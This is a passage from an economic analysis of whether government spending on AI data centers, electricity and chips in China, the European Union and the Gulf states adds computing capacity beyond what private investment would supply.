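But Wang attributes the gap partly to American restrictions and partly to Beijing's own decisions, including financial rules that cut off a major source of private funding in 2018 and a crackdown on internet companies that began in 2021. State investment that only replaces private money the state drove away adds nothing compared with leaving investors alone.

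There is some evidence that government funds find companies private investors have overlooked. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that Chinese government funds backed AI companies that looked weaker beforehand, but that these companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Among companies that received both government and private money, 71% got the government money first, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research center.

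This resembles Howell's result for small American grants, but it is weaker evidence because it lacks a funding cutoff like the one Howell used. A company can also double its software output more easily if it has written little to begin with.

SCCEI's brief *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?* reports that the average Chinese fund manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to keep government-linked capital out, and that the most successful private firms disliked such capital most. State money may therefore go mainly to managers who can't easily raise it elsewhere. That would make it more likely to add to what private capital already supplies, but less likely to reach the best companies.

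Government signals also spread resources thinly, because provincial funds and private investors crowd into whatever Beijing names as a priority. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total, many of them nearly identical. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called this a waste of computing power. Pooling compute would have helped the leading Chinese lab, but the rush of funding spread it out.

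### Electricity: the clearest success

Data centers in China rarely have to wait for power. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's index, reports that China has always kept an electricity reserve margin of at least 80%, meaning that its generating capacity exceeds peak demand by at least that much. This figure may overstate China's spare power, since solar panels count toward capacity but don't run at night. But construction times also suggest that power is rarely a bottleneck. Companies routinely finish 100-megawatt data centers in under 12 months, according to Everlyn and colleagues, who describe the country as largely free of power constraints, labor shortages and protests.

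Part of that speed comes from politics. China tightly controls dissent, as AFP reported from Guizhou province (The Standard's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI*), so builders face less of the local opposition that has slowed American projects. The state also owns the main grid companies, which plan to spend over 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion) between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years.

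Most of that grid would exist without AI, because it also serves factories, homes and electric cars. AI companies benefit from decades of state investment, but very little of it was originally meant for AI. The national data-center plan could grow to at least 5 trillion yuan once it includes the power system, according to some reports. Adding that figure to the grid companies' budgets would probably count some of the same power lines twice.

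Data centers in western China can also use surplus electricity from nearby wind and solar farms, which sometimes produce more than the grid can take. But the savings are modest because electricity makes up only about 5% of the total cost of a 400-megawatt AI data center over three years, according to an estimate in Irene and Nick's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*.

### Chips: the limit that money hasn't removed

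In July 2026 Goldman Sachs found that Chinese customers were moving into new data centers more slowly than expected, partly because both domestic and imported chips were scarce. 张 also reports that, by the bank's comparison, Chinese AI chips do only 10–30% as much computing per watt as imported ones, and installing the same amount of computing with them costs two to four times as much.

China's abundant electricity partly makes up for this. Domestic chips need about three to ten times as much power as imported ones to do the same computing, and Chinese data centers can usually get it. But measuring capacity in gigawatts therefore overstates how much computing China can do. A 100-megawatt site full of domestic chips does about as much computing as a site with 10–30 megawatts of imported ones.

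The state's own buying rules reduce what its money can buy. The draft data-center plan calls for domestic suppliers to provide at least 80% of the technology. If they get 80% of the money, and their equipment costs two to four times as much per unit of computing, each dollar buys

0.2 + 0.8 × (¼ to ½) = 0.4 to 0.6

times as much compute as it would if the state bought only imports. The plan's $60 billion a year would then be worth $24–36 billion. The government accepts that loss because it wants to depend less on American suppliers.

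Chinese companies can't freely import AI chips anyway. By June, the US Commerce Department had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, but The Insider reported that no chips had arrived. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese companies instead rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western cloud companies. These rentals give Chinese developers more compute but leave less for other customers.

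The Chinese government has spent heavily to make chips domestically. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, has raised money three times.

| Phase | Year | Size |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan ($21.8 billion) |
| II | 2019 | 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) |
| III | 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) |

The total, about $98 billion, is a little over a year and a half of TSMC's current capital budget. The fund backed SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, the memory company YMTC, and several makers of chipmaking equipment. Some of this money probably added to what private investors would have supplied, since they had little reason to finance a second-best chip industry while Chinese companies could buy from TSMC. Goldman Sachs now expects domestic suppliers to ship more than half of the AI chips sold in China in 2026, but export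 controls also contributed to this growth by giving Chinese customers a reason to buy local chips.

The fund hasn't closed the gap in quality. Export controls keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, so SMIC can't buy one at any price. Chinese engineers may eventually find another way to make the finest chips, and more money could help. Over one to three years, though, a larger fund mostly buys more of the chips China can already make. Deng reported in May that Alibaba and Tencent were raising their spending in the hope that new domestic chips would ease the shortage.

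### Empty data centers beside a shortage of compute

Local governments built many data centers that are little used. Irene and Nick describe one in a western city, which the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* first reported on. Less than half of its rack space held servers, and those servers ran at less than 30% of capacity, so less than 15% of the planned computing was taking place. China had nearly 150 such centers by late 2024, with almost 400 more planned or being built.

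Wang traces this partly to local officials' incentives. Officials change posts every three to five years, so they favor projects they can finish before their next review. They often require companies to reinvest locally, even if another place would suit the project better. Irene and Nick argue that western provinces also put too much weight on cheap electricity. Wang reports that many of the centers ran at 20–30% of capacity and that developers later scrapped more than 100 projects. The central government has since tightened approvals.

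The problem continued in 2026. In July, *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) described a nationwide scramble for data centers amid worries about overbuilding. In October, *Chine. Des centres de données vides* (Ferrario, 2026) argued that much of the installed capacity was still idle because lenders followed political priorities instead of expected returns. By contrast, Alibaba's chief executive said in May that nearly all of the company's server cards were in use (GMT Eight, *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending*, 2026).

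Both accounts can be true. Chinese companies built many older data centers for small customers, and Everlyn and colleagues argue that this history produced high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. Empty space in a building without good chips doesn't help Alibaba train a model, so vacancy rates are a poor measure of how much AI compute China is wasting. Published estimates of China's total data-center capacity also differ by a factor of 15. SemiAnalysis counts a little over 24 gigawatts in 2026, while Goldman Sachs expected 30 gigawatts a year earlier.

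Beijing is trying to put idle machines to work through a national platform. Official figures in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, about what one H100 can do with 16-bit numbers. If the official figures also count 16-bit operations, all of China had about as much AI compute as OpenAI did. The platform could assign work to 110,000 petaflops, or 7% of the national total. Even if all of that had been idle, using it fully would add no more than 24 days of growth does when compute triples every year.

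### New chips or moved chips?

A data center in Germany or Abu Dhabi adds to its host country's computing capacity, but it adds to the world's only if its chips would otherwise not exist or would sit unused. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a Gulf fund equips a site with 100,000 chips. Factories make 30,000 of them because of the fund's order, and another 10,000 would otherwise have sat in Virginia waiting for electricity. The world gains 40,000 working chips, and the other 60,000 would have been used in another country. With the supply elasticity of 0.5 used earlier for chips, about a third of what a small new buyer gets is extra production, though the share is much lower in the first year.

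In July 2026, the European Commission opened bidding for up to seven AI gigafactories, large data centers where companies, universities and public bodies could train and run models. It offers up to €10 billion of EU and national money and expects at least €20 billion from private investors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Even the full €30 billion, which would be spent over several years, is only about 5% of what the four big American companies plan to spend in 2026.

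*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) puts the committed part of the money at only about €1 billion. That matches the EU's own first-phase offer of up to €100 million for each of four smaller projects and €200 million for each of three larger ones. A second phase could add €4 billion, and member states are to match the EU's contribution.

None of the gigafactories is running yet. The Commission expects to pick winners by early 2027, and they have up to 18 months after signing to start operating, so some might not open until the second half of 2028. They will also be modest in size in their first phase. A smaller project must start with at least as many advanced processors as the most powerful of Europe's current public AI computing centers, which the Commission calls AI factories, and triple that number in the second phase (ITPro's *Applications open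 for EU AI gigafactories*).

An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals, but everyone who answered it knew that subsidies might follow, so the response doesn't show whether private investors would have built these sites in Europe anyway. The most useful part of the plan may be the EU's promise to buy computing time from the winners, because a guaranteed customer could help a European company borrow. The chips will still be American. Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm have signed letters of intent to help the projects get hardware, but while chips are scarce, most of those processors would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

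The Gulf states have more money ready and build faster. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans a five-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati technology group, is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In January a minister put the cost of the five-gigawatt project at over $30 billion (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). That figure can't include most of the chips, because filling a single gigawatt with H100s would cost about $33 billion at Berg and Ho's hardware prices.

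The state again adds most by supplying power. State-backed companies in the UAE are pairing 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with batteries to supply one gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and they are building a one-gigawatt gas plant for data centers, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The same group of companies plans the generation, the transmission lines and much of the demand, which avoids the American problem of each part of the project waiting for the others. A lab that moves chips to Abu Dhabi because it can't get electricity at home gets more use out of them, so part of that capacity adds to the world's total.

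The first 200 megawatts are late or nearly late. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said in May that they would start "very soon" and that the first chips had arrived (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026)). In late October, The National couldn't establish how far the first phase had progressed. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the country in March, and Reuters reported in September that officials were redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites, some underground. Each site will need its own grid connection and backup power, and spreading out the chips can make large training runs less efficient.

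Private companies would have built some data centers in the UAE even without state mobilization. Microsoft plans to spend more than $7.9 billion there from 2026 to 2029, according to Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), a promotional article. Probably nobody would have built a five-gigawatt campus there without the state, but OpenAI could have installed many of the same chips in Texas.

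Gulf sovereign wealth funds, which invest state savings, are also helping to finance American AI infrastructure, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some of the capital counted as private in the United States therefore comes from foreign governments. This money adds compute only if the American companies couldn't have raised it elsewhere.

### The three cases compared

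| | Private baseline | Public contribution | Constraint addressed | Evidence that the result was additional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | $70–118 billion of capital spending forecast for 2026 | Up to $56 billion in 2025; about $60 billion a year in a draft plan | Electricity and buildings; chips only in part | Plausible for chip factories; mixed for power, since the grid serves the whole economy; poor for idle data centers |
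| European Union | At least €20 billion hoped for from gigafactory investors | Up to €10 billion, with about €1 billion committed | Financing and a first customer | None yet, because no gigafactory is running |
| Gulf states (mainly the UAE) | Microsoft's $7.9 billion for 2026–2029, plus foreign partners' spending | A campus costing over $30 billion, partly with foreign partners, and new power plants | Electricity and sites | Good for power plants; weak for chips, which could mostly have run elsewhere |

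China's government put large sums into both power and chips. It got abundant electricity but still can't make or freely import the best chips. This is the most informative comparison because it is within one country, so differences between countries can't explain the contrast.

Comparisons across the three rows are much weaker evidence. Governments tend to spend where private investors are scarce, so high public spending beside low private spending doesn't show that one replaced the other. China's progress in AI doesn't show how much state funding added, either. By March 2026 its best models trailed America's by only 2.7% in Stanford's index, despite far less private investment. State funding may have helped, but so did more efficient methods and the ability to learn from American research.

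American and Chinese labs also face different limits on chips. American labs can buy Nvidia's newest chips if TSMC makes enough of them, while Chinese labs need both that supply and permission from two governments. A public dollar would therefore buy more compute for an American lab than for a Chinese one, but public money in the United States would also compete with far more private money for the same chips.
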